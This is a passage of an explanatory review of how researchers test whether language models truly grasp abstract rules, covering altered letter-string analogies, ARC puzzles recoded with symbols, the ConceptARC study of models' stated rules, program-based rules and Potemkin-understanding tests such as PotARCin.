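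Among altered puzzles, researchers have argued most about letter-string analogies. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people say i j k m, replacing the last letter with its successor. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on many such problems. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that the model might be reproducing its training data, and tested the model with rearranged alphabets.

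Suppose the solver gets an alphabet in which e and m have swapped places. Then a b c d becomes a b c m, and the right answer for i j k l is i j k e. The rule is still "replace the last letter with its successor", but a solver that relies on the ordinary alphabet will answer i j k m.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger version of this test, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet or replacing it with a list of symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet and averaged 75%. The GPT models got worse as the alphabets became stranger, and GPT-4 averaged 45%. On harder problems, where the target letters might also be doubled or reversed, people did badly too and the contrast was smaller.

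But a model may fail an altered problem for reasons unrelated to analogy. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a rearranged alphabet forces the model to count positions in a list, which language models did poorly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions of letters and did about as well as people.

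Lewis and Mitchell checked that their models could usually name the next letter in a rearranged alphabet. This makes the counting explanation less convincing for their results but doesn't rule it out, because naming one letter is easier than keeping track of several letters within a problem.

Webb and colleagues also found that GPT-4 usually explained the rule accurately when it answered correctly, and that 46% of its wrong answers followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of human errors in the earlier paper. The scores alone had shown that the altered problems were harder for the model, but not why.

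Lewis and Mitchell found an equally odd weakness in GPT-4 using digit matrices, three-by-three arrays of digits modelled on Raven's matrices, normally with the blank at the bottom right. GPT-4 got 81% of the standard matrices right but only 48% when the blank could be anywhere, although it could locate the blank in all nine positions. People scored 72% and 77% respectively. GPT-4 may have done worse because language models write from left to right, which makes a blank at the end easier to fill.

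On a set of 18 story analogies with two options each, GPT-4 was right 16 times when the correct story came first and 11 times when it came second. Reporting only the overall score of 75% would have hidden this difference. These were 2023 models, and newer ones may well handle both changes better.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

ARC's colours have an arbitrary numerical code, so changing the code should not affect a solver that uses the intended rule. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a punctuation mark or similar symbol and gave the puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With their substitutions, the test input of the largest-shape puzzle would look like this:

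```
Digits             Symbols

4 0 0 0 0 0        # ! ! ! ! !
0 0 0 7 7 7        ! ! ! ^ ^ ^
0 0 0 7 7 7        ! ! ! ^ ^ ^
0 0 0 0 0 0        ! ! ! ! ! !
1 1 0 0 0 0        ? ? ! ! ! !
```

The largest shape is still the largest, but there is no longer a highest number. They ran the model twice on each version of the public evaluation puzzles:

| Puzzles | Run | Digits | Symbols | Drop in points |
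|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is much larger than the difference of about four points between runs. The evidence from ARC-AGI-2 is weaker, since the two drops amount to only about seven and twelve of the 120 puzzles. Beger and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, conclude that training on ARC has overfitted models such as GPT-5.2 to the digits and that the models may be using numerical shortcuts. If they are right, the usual scores overstate how well these models would do on unfamiliar puzzles.

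Overfitting is plausible, given the earlier signs that models have trained on ARC data. But a model might also do worse because grids of punctuation marks are harder for it to process, as its training data probably contained far more tables of numbers.

An older experiment supports this alternative. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) replaced ARC's digits with random tokens, the word fragments and characters that a language model reads as single units. The number of puzzles that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved fell from 85 to about 44 out of 800. On newly generated sequences, where the model had to learn operations such as reversing or swapping items, the same change lowered accuracy from 75% to 58%. The model could not have memorized these sequences, and operations like these do not depend on numerical values, so unfamiliar tokens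 seem enough to cause a substantial drop. However, random word fragments are stranger than punctuation marks, and GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model than text-davinci-003.

Mirchandani and colleagues also point out that when a puzzle is encoded as text, some models read "86" as one token instead of two, which can hide a pattern in the individual digits. The order of the cells matters too. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas reports that letting models attempt puzzles both row by row and column by column can as much as double their performance.

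On the digit matrices, by contrast, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, falling from 81% to 79%. The comparison is a little uneven because they had to leave out problems about increasing or decreasing numbers, which make no sense with symbols. A matrix also has only nine entries, while an ARC grid can have 900 cells, so a small difficulty in reading each symbol could lower accuracy much more in ARC.

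GPT-5.2's score therefore probably dropped because of some combination of overfitting and unfamiliar tokens, in unknown proportions. The digits don't explain most of the model's success, since replacing them with symbols caused a net loss on ARC-AGI-1 of only about one in six of the puzzles it had solved. That doesn't show that it solved the rest with the intended rules, because shortcuts based on position or density are still available when the puzzles use symbols.

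A solver can also work without the numerical code. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a small network that treats all colour symbols alike by design, so it can't use the fact that 7 is higher than 4. The network did about as well on ARC as the Tiny Recursive Model, which learns from many recoloured copies of each puzzle.

Shuffling the digits would help to separate the possible explanations for GPT-5.2's 14-point drop. Black could remain 0 while the other nine colours exchanged numbers. The tokens would still be familiar, and numerical coincidences would be about as common as before, though in different puzzles. But a model that had learned ARC's standard colour code would lose that advantage. If the score fell by 14 points again, practice with the standard code would be the best explanation. If it stayed the same, the original drop would more likely be due to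 unfamiliar symbols or the loss of numerical shortcuts.

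## Asking the solver to state its rule: the ConceptARC study

Another way to check whether a model relies on colour numbers is to ask it for its rule. Beger and colleagues did this for all of ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles grouped by concept. They found that accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the intended concepts when the puzzles came as text, and understated it when they came as images. They first posted the study in October 2025 and have since revised it. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, a preliminary workshop paper on OpenAI's o3 alone, appeared around the same time as the first version.

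### A rule and a grid for every puzzle

The main comparison covers o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers gave each model the 480 ConceptARC test inputs as separate puzzles, with one attempt at each. They varied whether the grids came as rows of digits or as images, and whether the model could write and run Python code. Each answer had to contain a transformation rule in words and an output grid in digits.

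The human answers came from the 2023 study that introduced ConceptARC. Participants saw the puzzles as coloured grids, drew their outputs with an editing tool and described the rules they had used. Beger and colleagues counted only the participants' first attempts.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand as correct-intended, correct-unintended or incorrect, the last meaning that the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

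In one puzzle, a shape lies on a patterned background and the solver has to extract it. A participant wrote that the solution was the shape on top of the pattern, which is correct-intended. Given the puzzle as text, o3 looked for the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, then cropped the grid to the smallest rectangle containing that colour. This works on every demonstration, but it has nothing to do with extracting an object, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended. Given the image, o3 proposed cropping around a closed loop and recolouring the rest of the crop, which doesn't fit the demonstrations.

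One team member classified each rule by comparing it with a reference rule from ConceptARC's designers. A second member reviewed the label, and the team discussed doubtful cases. They had tried using language models as judges, but the results weren't good enough. The team classified the rules from 5,760 model answers, which included o3 in every setting but Claude and Gemini only at medium reasoning effort with Python available.

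### Accuracy with text and with images

The table below shows the share of the 480 puzzles that each reasoning model solved at medium effort. It includes o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model whose rules the team did not sort.

| Model | Text | Text with Python | Image | Image with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.8% | 77.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
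| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |

People got 73% right on their first attempt. The 91% reported for the same experiment in 2023 was based on three attempts. By the usual measure, the two OpenAI models were slightly better than people at these puzzles when given them as text. Older models that answer without extended reasoning did far worse. GPT-4o, for example, solved 14.6% of the puzzles when given them as text and none when given them as images.

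Some of the text answers marked wrong were correct except for their formatting. The scoring followed ARC Prize's practice of rejecting grids in the wrong format, such as those with rows enclosed in brackets. When the researchers accepted any readable format, Claude's score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost the same as the human score. Most other scores changed little.

With images, the models failed in more basic ways, often misjudging the size of the grid. Without Python, o3 did no better at medium effort than at low effort. Python helped the OpenAI models because they could use image-processing software to locate the cells.

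Accuracy also depended on how much the solver had to draw. With text input and Python, o3 solved 80% of the counting puzzles and 47% of the clean-up puzzles, while people solved 61% and 89%. The answer to a counting puzzle is often a single short row or column. A clean-up puzzle requires the solver to reproduce the whole grid without the stray cells, so a model that understands the puzzle has many more chances to make a mistake.

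### The rules behind the correct answers

The next table covers only correct grids. The models had text input and Python, while people saw images.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

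About 27% of correct answers from o3 (99 of 363 grids) and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. More reasoning and access to Python made little difference. In each of o3's four text settings, between 67% and 73% of correct answers came with an intended rule.

A model can give a correct grid along with an incorrect rule. Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers, gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes. Claude stated a humanlike rule about orientation. o3's rule did not even fit the demonstrations, but by chance it gave the right grid for the test input. Gemini's rule used a property of the colour numbers and fit the demonstrations, but it gave the wrong grid for the test input. Grading only the grids would have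 marked o3 correct and Gemini incorrect, without showing that neither rule was based on orientation.

The models also compare differently when judged by their rules. With text and Python, o3 solved 21 percentage points more puzzles than Claude. But each model stated the intended rule for about 57% of the puzzles, including those it got wrong. Claude stated it for 64 puzzles that it got wrong, and o3 for only 11. Formatting explains some of Claude's errors but probably not most, since accepting other formats added only about 20 correct answers in this setting.

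With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid:

| Model, with images and Python | Stated the intended rule | Produced the correct grid | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% | 10.8 (6.2 to 15.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% | 7.5 (4.3 to 10.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% | 17.7 (14.0 to 21.4) |

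o3 stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid for 94 puzzles, and it drew the right grid without stating the intended rule for 42. These mismatches partly cancel out, leaving a difference between its rule and grid accuracy of 52 puzzles, or 10.8% of 480.

Poor vision probably explains most of the first group. Beger and colleagues found signs of misperception in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's. These signs included a wrong grid size, a slightly misplaced object or a colour converted to the wrong digit.

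### Three unintended rules

The unintended rules in the study range from near misses to rules that people would be unlikely to think of. The three rules below come from the study, but the grids are made up and simplified to show how each rule works and when it would fail.

**Ordering by colour code.** In a puzzle from the "above and below" group, the solver has to notice a colour that is out of place and extend it upwards. Suppose that a blue block (1) contains one green cell (3), and everything above that cell within the block should turn green:

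```
Input              Correct output

0 1 1 1 0          0 1 3 1 0
0 1 1 1 0          0 1 3 1 0
0 1 3 1 0          0 1 3 1 0
0 1 1 1 0          0 1 1 1 0
```

o3's rule started from the cells with the highest number. From each of them it looked straight up and overwrote cells of the other colour until it met something else. Here the highest number is 3, so the rule starts at the green cell, goes up through two blue cells and turns both green. The output is correct. The rule fitted the real demonstrations because the odd colour happened to have the higher number in both of them.

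Now suppose that the block is yellow (4) and the odd cell is red (2):

```
Input              Correct output     Output of o3's rule

0 4 4 4 0          0 4 2 4 0          0 4 4 4 0
0 4 4 4 0          0 4 2 4 0          0 4 4 4 0
0 4 2 4 0          0 4 2 4 0          0 4 4 4 0
0 4 4 4 0          0 4 4 4 0          0 4 4 4 0
```

The block now has the highest number. Because the cell above the yellow cell is red, the rule replaces it with yellow, deleting the red cell it should have extended. Someone looking at the colours would see the two puzzles as the same.

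**Neighbour voting in place of objects.** Clean-up puzzles ask the solver to remove stray cells and leave the real objects intact. For one of them, o3 gave each cell the most common colour among the cells directly above, below, left and right of it. Here is a red rectangle (2) with two stray grey cells (5):

```
Input                  Correct output

0 0 0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 2 2 2 2 0 0          0 2 2 2 2 0 0
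0 2 5 2 2 0 5          0 2 2 2 2 0 0
0 2 2 2 2 0 0          0 2 2 2 2 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The grey cell inside the rectangle has four red neighbours and turns red. The grey cell at the right-hand edge has three black neighbours and turns black. The corners of the rectangle have two red and two black neighbours, so they keep their colour if a tie changes nothing. The vote gives the correct output without using the concept of a rectangle.

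The vote would fail on thinner objects. The end of a line one cell thick has one neighbour in the line and three black ones, so the vote would erase it. The vote would also tie on a stray cell at a corner of the rectangle, which would have two red neighbours and two black ones. A person would see that the corner was missing and fill it in.

**Density in place of depth.** Some puzzles show overlapping shapes and ask about the one at the bottom of the stack. Claude instead chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that contains them. In the left-hand grid below, a blue rectangle (1) covers one corner of a red square (2):

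```
Density works        Density fails

2 2 2 2 0 0          2 2 2 2 2
2 2 2 2 0 0          2 2 1 2 2
2 2 1 1 1 1          2 1 1 1 2
2 2 1 1 1 1          2 2 1 2 2
0 0 1 1 1 1          2 2 2 2 2
```

Twelve red cells are visible in a 4-by-4 area, a density of 0.75. The blue rectangle fills its own area, so its density is 1. Covering part of a shape lowers its density, so choosing the shape with the lower density correctly identifies red as the bottom shape. In the right-hand grid, a blue cross lies on a red square. The square has 20 of its 25 cells visible, a density of 0.8, while the cross has 5 cells in a 3-by-3 area, a density of 0.56, so applying the same rule wrongly selects the cross, which is on top.

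This is the rule mentioned earlier that gives the right answer for every test input in its puzzle. The models generally had trouble with stacks of shapes. With text input, 71% of their rules that fitted the demonstrations in these puzzles were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across all concepts. Few of the rules mentioned depth.

### Objects and cells

The examples suggest that the models reason in terms of cells and numbers where people reason in terms of objects. To check this, Beger and colleagues drew up a list of object terms, such as "shape", "rectangle" and "line", and a list of grid terms, such as "cell", "row", "value" and "neighbour". They counted how many rules used at least one word from each list. They included only rules that came with correct grids, 2,456 from people and 914 from the three models, which were given text input.

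People were much more likely than the models to use object terms and much less likely to use grid terms. The difference in object terms held even among intended rules alone, so the models' greater use of unintended rules doesn't fully explain it. The models also used object terms less in their unintended rules than in their intended ones, whereas people did not. People's unintended rules apparently still described objects but relied on the wrong feature of them. A separate count found that people used words related to the puzzle's concept more often than the models did for 13 of the 16 concepts, though some of the differences were small.

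The researchers call the word counts preliminary because they chose the words after looking through the rules. Some choices are debatable. For example, "number" is on the grid list, so a rule about "the number of shapes" counts as using both a grid term and an object term. A bigger problem is that the models read rows of digits while people looked at pictures. A model could therefore describe rows and values because of the format it was given, even if it had recognized a rectangle in them.

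### How far the labels can be trusted

Sorting rules by hand involves judgement. To see how much, four annotators independently classified 192 rules, a quarter of them from people and the rest from the three models. Any two annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

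Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.70, which implies a chance agreement of about 49%. By convention, 0.70 counts as substantial agreement, but any two annotators still disagreed on about one rule in seven.

Random labelling errors can't easily explain the difference between 27% and 7%, because they would tend to shrink it. A consistent bias could explain it: rules about rows and values often sound as if a model wrote them, and an annotator who expects models to use shortcuts might judge those rules more strictly.

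The models were also inconsistent across runs. The researchers ran each one three times on 48 test inputs, with text and without Python. Each model's rules fell into the same class in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the inputs. Labelling errors probably account for only part of this, since any two runs matched just 66% to 71% of the time, well below the agreement between two annotators reading the same rule. o3's answers were more consistent than its rules, and were either right in all three runs or wrong in all three for 81% of the inputs. The overall share of each kind of rule changed little between runs, so the study is better evidence of how often a model states unintended rules than of how it solves any particular puzzle.

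The evidence about people is weaker. For about 19% of their correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving out these answers raises the share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them had relied on unintended or incorrect rules, the share would be 26%, just below o3's 27% and above Claude's 19%. That extreme case is unlikely, but a person who can't explain an answer clearly may well be less likely to have the intended rule in mind. Excluding participants who gave nonsensical descriptions in 2023 probably also made the remaining people look more articulate than average.

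The experimenters collected no rules for people's wrong answers, so we don't know how often people grasped the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, as the models often did with images.

People and models also worked from different inputs. A person who had to solve the puzzles from rows of digits might start using the digits too. Beger and colleagues accept that this is untested, but reply that they are questioning claims others have made from high scores on that same text encoding. When o3 solved puzzles from images with Python, 30% of its correct answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, so reading text may not be the main cause of such rules. This is only a partial check, because the model could use Python to turn the images back into numbers and may have solved an unusual selection of puzzles.

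The prompt may also have affected the rules the models gave. The researchers asked for a transformation rule, but not for the simplest rule or the one a person would give. A model about to fill in a grid might describe how to fill it in, even if it could also have named the concept. The researchers kept the text prompt close to the one ARC Prize had used for o3, and they acknowledge that other prompts might improve performance.

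ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so the models may have seen its puzzles in training. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested eight open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download) on the original puzzles and on 1,600 new ones covering the same concepts. Average accuracy was 54% on the originals and 31% on the new puzzles. Familiarity could explain some of the difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, the solver has to draw the count as coloured bars on top of the input grid.

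Finally, the models are old as of December 2026, and the team never ran them at high effort. A follow-up paper, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it used programs and other tasks instead of sorting stated rules. The 27% therefore describes models from 2025 and isn't an estimate for current ones.

### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

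Even if every label is right, one can object to the standard used to assign them. The solver sees only the demonstrations, and a correct-unintended rule fits them. Downes (2025) complains that the examples don't determine the rule, so the solver has to guess what the task's author intended. He sees this as an ordinary problem of induction, and doubts that people reason by finding such rules.

He is right that the demonstrations are ambiguous in principle, but people seem to have little trouble guessing the intended rule. For 476 of the 480 puzzles, at least one person who solved the puzzle stated the intended rule, and about nine in ten of the human rules that could be classified were intended ones.

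More demonstrations would leave the solver less to guess about the rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on their new puzzles, and it solved 18% of the test inputs with three examples per puzzle and 77% with 24. They suspect that with only three examples the network had learned partial rules or shortcuts. However, the additional examples also gave the network much more training data, which would help even if the original three had made the rule perfectly clear.

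A rule that people agree on isn't necessarily the only good one. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) criticize what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the habit of treating any difference between a model's strategy and a human one as evidence that the model's solution lacks generality, even when the model performs as well as people do. Their example is a model that learns a general method of addition different from the one people use. It would be strange to deny that this model can add just because its method is unfamiliar. They judge a strategy by whether it is robust and generalizes. In an earlier version of the paper, they contrast this model with one that looks up memorized sums. The second model can't add, because it would fail on new sums.

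The paper predates the ConceptARC study, but its objection applies directly to the study. "Intended" means intended by a human designer, and ConceptARC uses concepts that people find natural. If a model finds a different rule that works just as well, calling that rule a shortcut assumes the point in dispute.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against the opposite error of taking every failure as a lack of competence, and the study supports this warning. For example, a model may be able to state the rule but still fail because it can't judge the size of the grid.

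Beger and colleagues agree that reasoning unlike ours can be valuable, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. They give two reasons for using the human standard anyway. First, ARC is supposed to measure humanlike abstraction, and people have cited high scores as evidence that models have it. Scores reached in some other way don't support that claim. Second, they argue that models need to grasp human abstractions to generalize and explain their reasoning in ways people can understand.

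The first reason seems sound, but it only concerns what one may conclude from a score. The dispute with Millière and Rathkopf depends on the second, specifically on whether unintended rules generalize worse. The study's figures give some indication. With text and Python, o3's grid was correct 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule (264 of 275 puzzles) and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one (76 of 137). Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 95% and 54%. Both kinds of rule fit the demonstrations, but given these results, most of the unintended ones do not look like equally good alternatives. Part of the difference may arise because models resort to unintended rules on harder puzzles, where they also make more slips.

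If an unintended rule has a 55% chance of getting each input right, and the inputs are independent, it would get all three of a ConceptARC puzzle's inputs right only about one time in six. Requiring all three answers to be correct would therefore catch most such rules, though not the density rule, which gives some support to answer-only tests.

The category also includes rules that are much better than the average. The study's examples of unintended rules include one that Gemini gave for a puzzle about inside and outside. It turned a magenta cell black if the cell touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. This is close to the program for the green-outline puzzle that starts from the edges and always gives the intended output. Gemini's rule would remove only the rim of a solid magenta block outside the shape, but a small correction would fix that. The colour-number rule can't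 be repaired in the same way, because a cell's colour number doesn't indicate whether the cell is out of place.

Both rules are accurately called "unintended", but the label hides the difference that Millière and Rathkopf care about. Measuring that difference would require applying each rule to new grids where it might give a different answer from the intended rule. This is hard when a rule is stated in English, because the sentence may not specify what happens in a tie or at the edge of the grid.

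## Rules written as programs and the same rule put to several uses

A rule in a formal language has only one meaning, so a computer can check it without anyone interpreting the wording. If the rule is a program, the computer can compare the program's outputs with those of a trusted program, though this doesn't show which concepts the solver used.

### Naming the relations in a matrix

The simplest formal language is a fixed list of labels. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, used one for computer-generated puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices. Each puzzle follows one to four relations, each with a type (such as progression), a kind of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute (such as size or colour). The researchers trained a network to pick the right figure from eight options and to predict which of 12 labels applied to the puzzle.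 Because the program that made the puzzles recorded the correct labels, a computer could mark both answers.

The network picked the right figure 87.4% of the time when its labels were right and 34.8% of the time when they were wrong. The type of relation mattered most. Accuracy was 86.8% when the network labelled it correctly and 32.1% when it didn't. The network's overall accuracy was 76.9%, which implies that it labelled about 80% of the puzzles correctly and that about 9% of its correct answers came with wrong labels.

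The labels are a separate output, however, and the choice of figure need not depend on them. A hard puzzle could cause errors in both. The list also loses information, because a progression in the colour of shapes combined with an XOR relation in the type of lines gets the same labels as a progression in the colour of lines combined with an XOR relation in the type of shapes.

Learning the labels raised the network's accuracy from 62.6% to 76.9% on familiar kinds of puzzle, and from 41.9% to 56.3% on new pairings of familiar relations. But when sizes or shades fell outside the range it had trained on, accuracy was low either way, at 17.2% without the labels and 15.5% with them.

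A later network, described in *Attention on Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2019), got each of the 12 labels right more than 90% of the time. Many of its full descriptions may still have been wrong. If errors were independent, a network with 90% accuracy on each label would get all 12 right on only 28% of puzzles.

### Writing a program or drawing the grid

No fixed list of labels covers ARC's rules, so solvers that state them formally usually write Python. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of solver. One writes programs and keeps those that fit the demonstrations, while the other outputs the grid directly. Both started from the same small language model and trained on the same puzzles, yet one failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. This split changed little when the researchers retrained the models from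 different random starting points. On ConceptARC, the program writer was better at counting, and the direct solver was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

The strongest ARC systems of 2024 therefore used both methods. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that the best single entry of each kind scored around 40%. Li and colleagues' combined system tried programs first and used the direct answer only if no program fitted the demonstrations. It solved 56.75% of the public evaluation puzzles, while the program writer alone solved 38%. Roughly a third of the combined system's correct answers seem to have come from the direct solver, which gives no rule to check.

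When a program produces the answer, we know exactly which rule produced it, but that rule may still be wrong. About 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations gave the wrong grid for the test input. The share of programs that use an unintended rule is probably higher, since some will have got the single test input right by coincidence.

### Potemkin understanding

A correct program shows that a solver can express a rule. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model that can express a concept can also use it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

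Their argument starts with why exams work for people. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haikus wrongly. A well-chosen question exposes the mistake, so the examiner doesn't have to ask the other possible questions.

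Formally, an interpretation *f* of a concept sorts all relevant statements and examples into valid and invalid. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*<sub>h</sub> the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* for which

$$f \in F_h \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

No person who misunderstands the concept could get every question in *S* right. A model has Potemkin understanding if it gets them all right but still misinterprets the concept. This is possible if models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, and an exam designed for people then doesn't show what a model has understood.

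Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40% of the time to edit one as asked. They misjudged about 27% of the examples they were given to judge, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because it uses a scale where coin-flipping scores 1.

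The researchers looked through the models' failures and concluded that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not measure how people would do on the same tasks. Their conclusion is plausible for many of the examples. However, plenty of people who could define a Shakespearean sonnet could not write one, because writing in a required form is a separate skill.

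A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing two answers from the same model. The model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and the researchers then asked it, in a separate query, whether the result was an example. The two answers conflicted in about 11% of cases on average, with rates from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A model with a mistaken but stable idea of slant rhyme would not contradict itself in this way. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar measure, how often a model uses a concept the same way when generating and when evaluating. Agreement does not show that the model is right, since it can be wrong both times.

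### PotARCin: five tasks for each puzzle

In PotARCin, Beger and colleagues apply this idea to ARC, where the "concept" is a rule that the model has just inferred from a few demonstrations. They need two programs for each puzzle, a generator that makes new examples and a verifier that computes the correct output for any input. For the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, they mostly reused programs that others had written, including entries from a contest to write the shortest possible solutions, and wrote only six verifiers themselves. When Mondorf and colleagues extend ConceptARC, they work in the opposite order and create the program before any of the grids. Their software forms each new rule by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action.

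Even when a machine checks the programs, a person has to decide what the rule is, and the choice of generator can greatly change the results. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, and its position determines the row's colour. One published generator also makes wider grids, in which each row has three regions and the colour depends on which region contains the odd cell. This broader rule is consistent with the demonstrations, but nobody could infer it from them. When Beger and colleagues tested models' programs on examples from the collection that includes this generator, accuracy fell to about 3%. They instead used a collection that stays closer to the original demonstrations.

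Each model gets the demonstrations and one of five tasks, in a new conversation each time. For the green-outline puzzle, the tasks would be:

- Definition: write a Python program that fills closed green outlines with yellow. It must give the right grid for the demonstrations, the original test input and about 300 generated examples.
- Classification: look at five new pairs of grids and say which of them follow the rule. All five judgements must be right.
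- Constrained Generation: make up a new input and its output.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing more than 70% of the cells in either grid.
- Inversion: given an output, find an input that would produce it. Here it is enough to turn the yellow cells black.

Classification and Editing need false examples that look plausible. The grids below are made up to show three of the methods:

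```
Input              Correct output

3 3 3 0 3 0 3      3 3 3 0 3 0 3
3 0 3 0 3 0 3      3 4 3 0 3 0 3
3 3 3 0 3 3 3      3 3 3 0 3 3 3

Human error        Damaged verifier   Colour flip

3 3 3 0 3 4 3      3 3 3 4 3 4 3      3 3 3 0 8 0 8
3 4 3 0 3 4 3      3 4 3 4 3 4 3      3 4 3 0 8 0 8
3 3 3 0 3 3 3      3 3 3 4 3 3 3      3 3 3 0 8 8 8
```

The human errors are wrong answers that people gave in an earlier study of ARC. A damaged verifier is the correct program with a step removed, in this case the step that spares black cells connected to the edge. A colour flip recolours one cell and any connected cells of the same colour. For Classification, the researchers also pair an input with the output of a different example, or take a whole pair from another puzzle with a similar rule. They run the verifier on every false example to make sure it breaks the intended rule.

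### Scores on one task and on all five

The table shows results for the 400 public puzzles, averaged over two runs. The last column is the product of the five task scores, which is the share of puzzles a model would pass on all five tasks if its failures were independent.

| Model | Correct grid | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five | All five, if independent |
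|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 88.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 71.5% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 42.4% | 64.6% | 68.6% | 76.6% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 63.5% | 71.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

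The models produced the correct grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five tasks for only 21% to 58%. The two measures also ranked the models differently. Gemini and Claude produced almost the same share of correct grids but were 21 percentage points apart on passing all five tasks. Kimi produced the fewest correct grids, yet it passed all five tasks for nearly twice as many puzzles as MiniMax. Kimi also wrote a correct program for slightly more puzzles than it solved directly, which suggests that it often found the rule but made mistakes when writing out the grid.

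Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, which no model could have seen in training. Output accuracy on these ranged from 17% to 64%, and models passed all five tasks in 1% to 8% of attempts. The new puzzles are also harder, and the team checked their difficulty only by confirming that at least one member other than the puzzle's author could solve each one. Each model attempted the 50 puzzles twice, so the best model passed all five tasks eight times and the worst passed them once.

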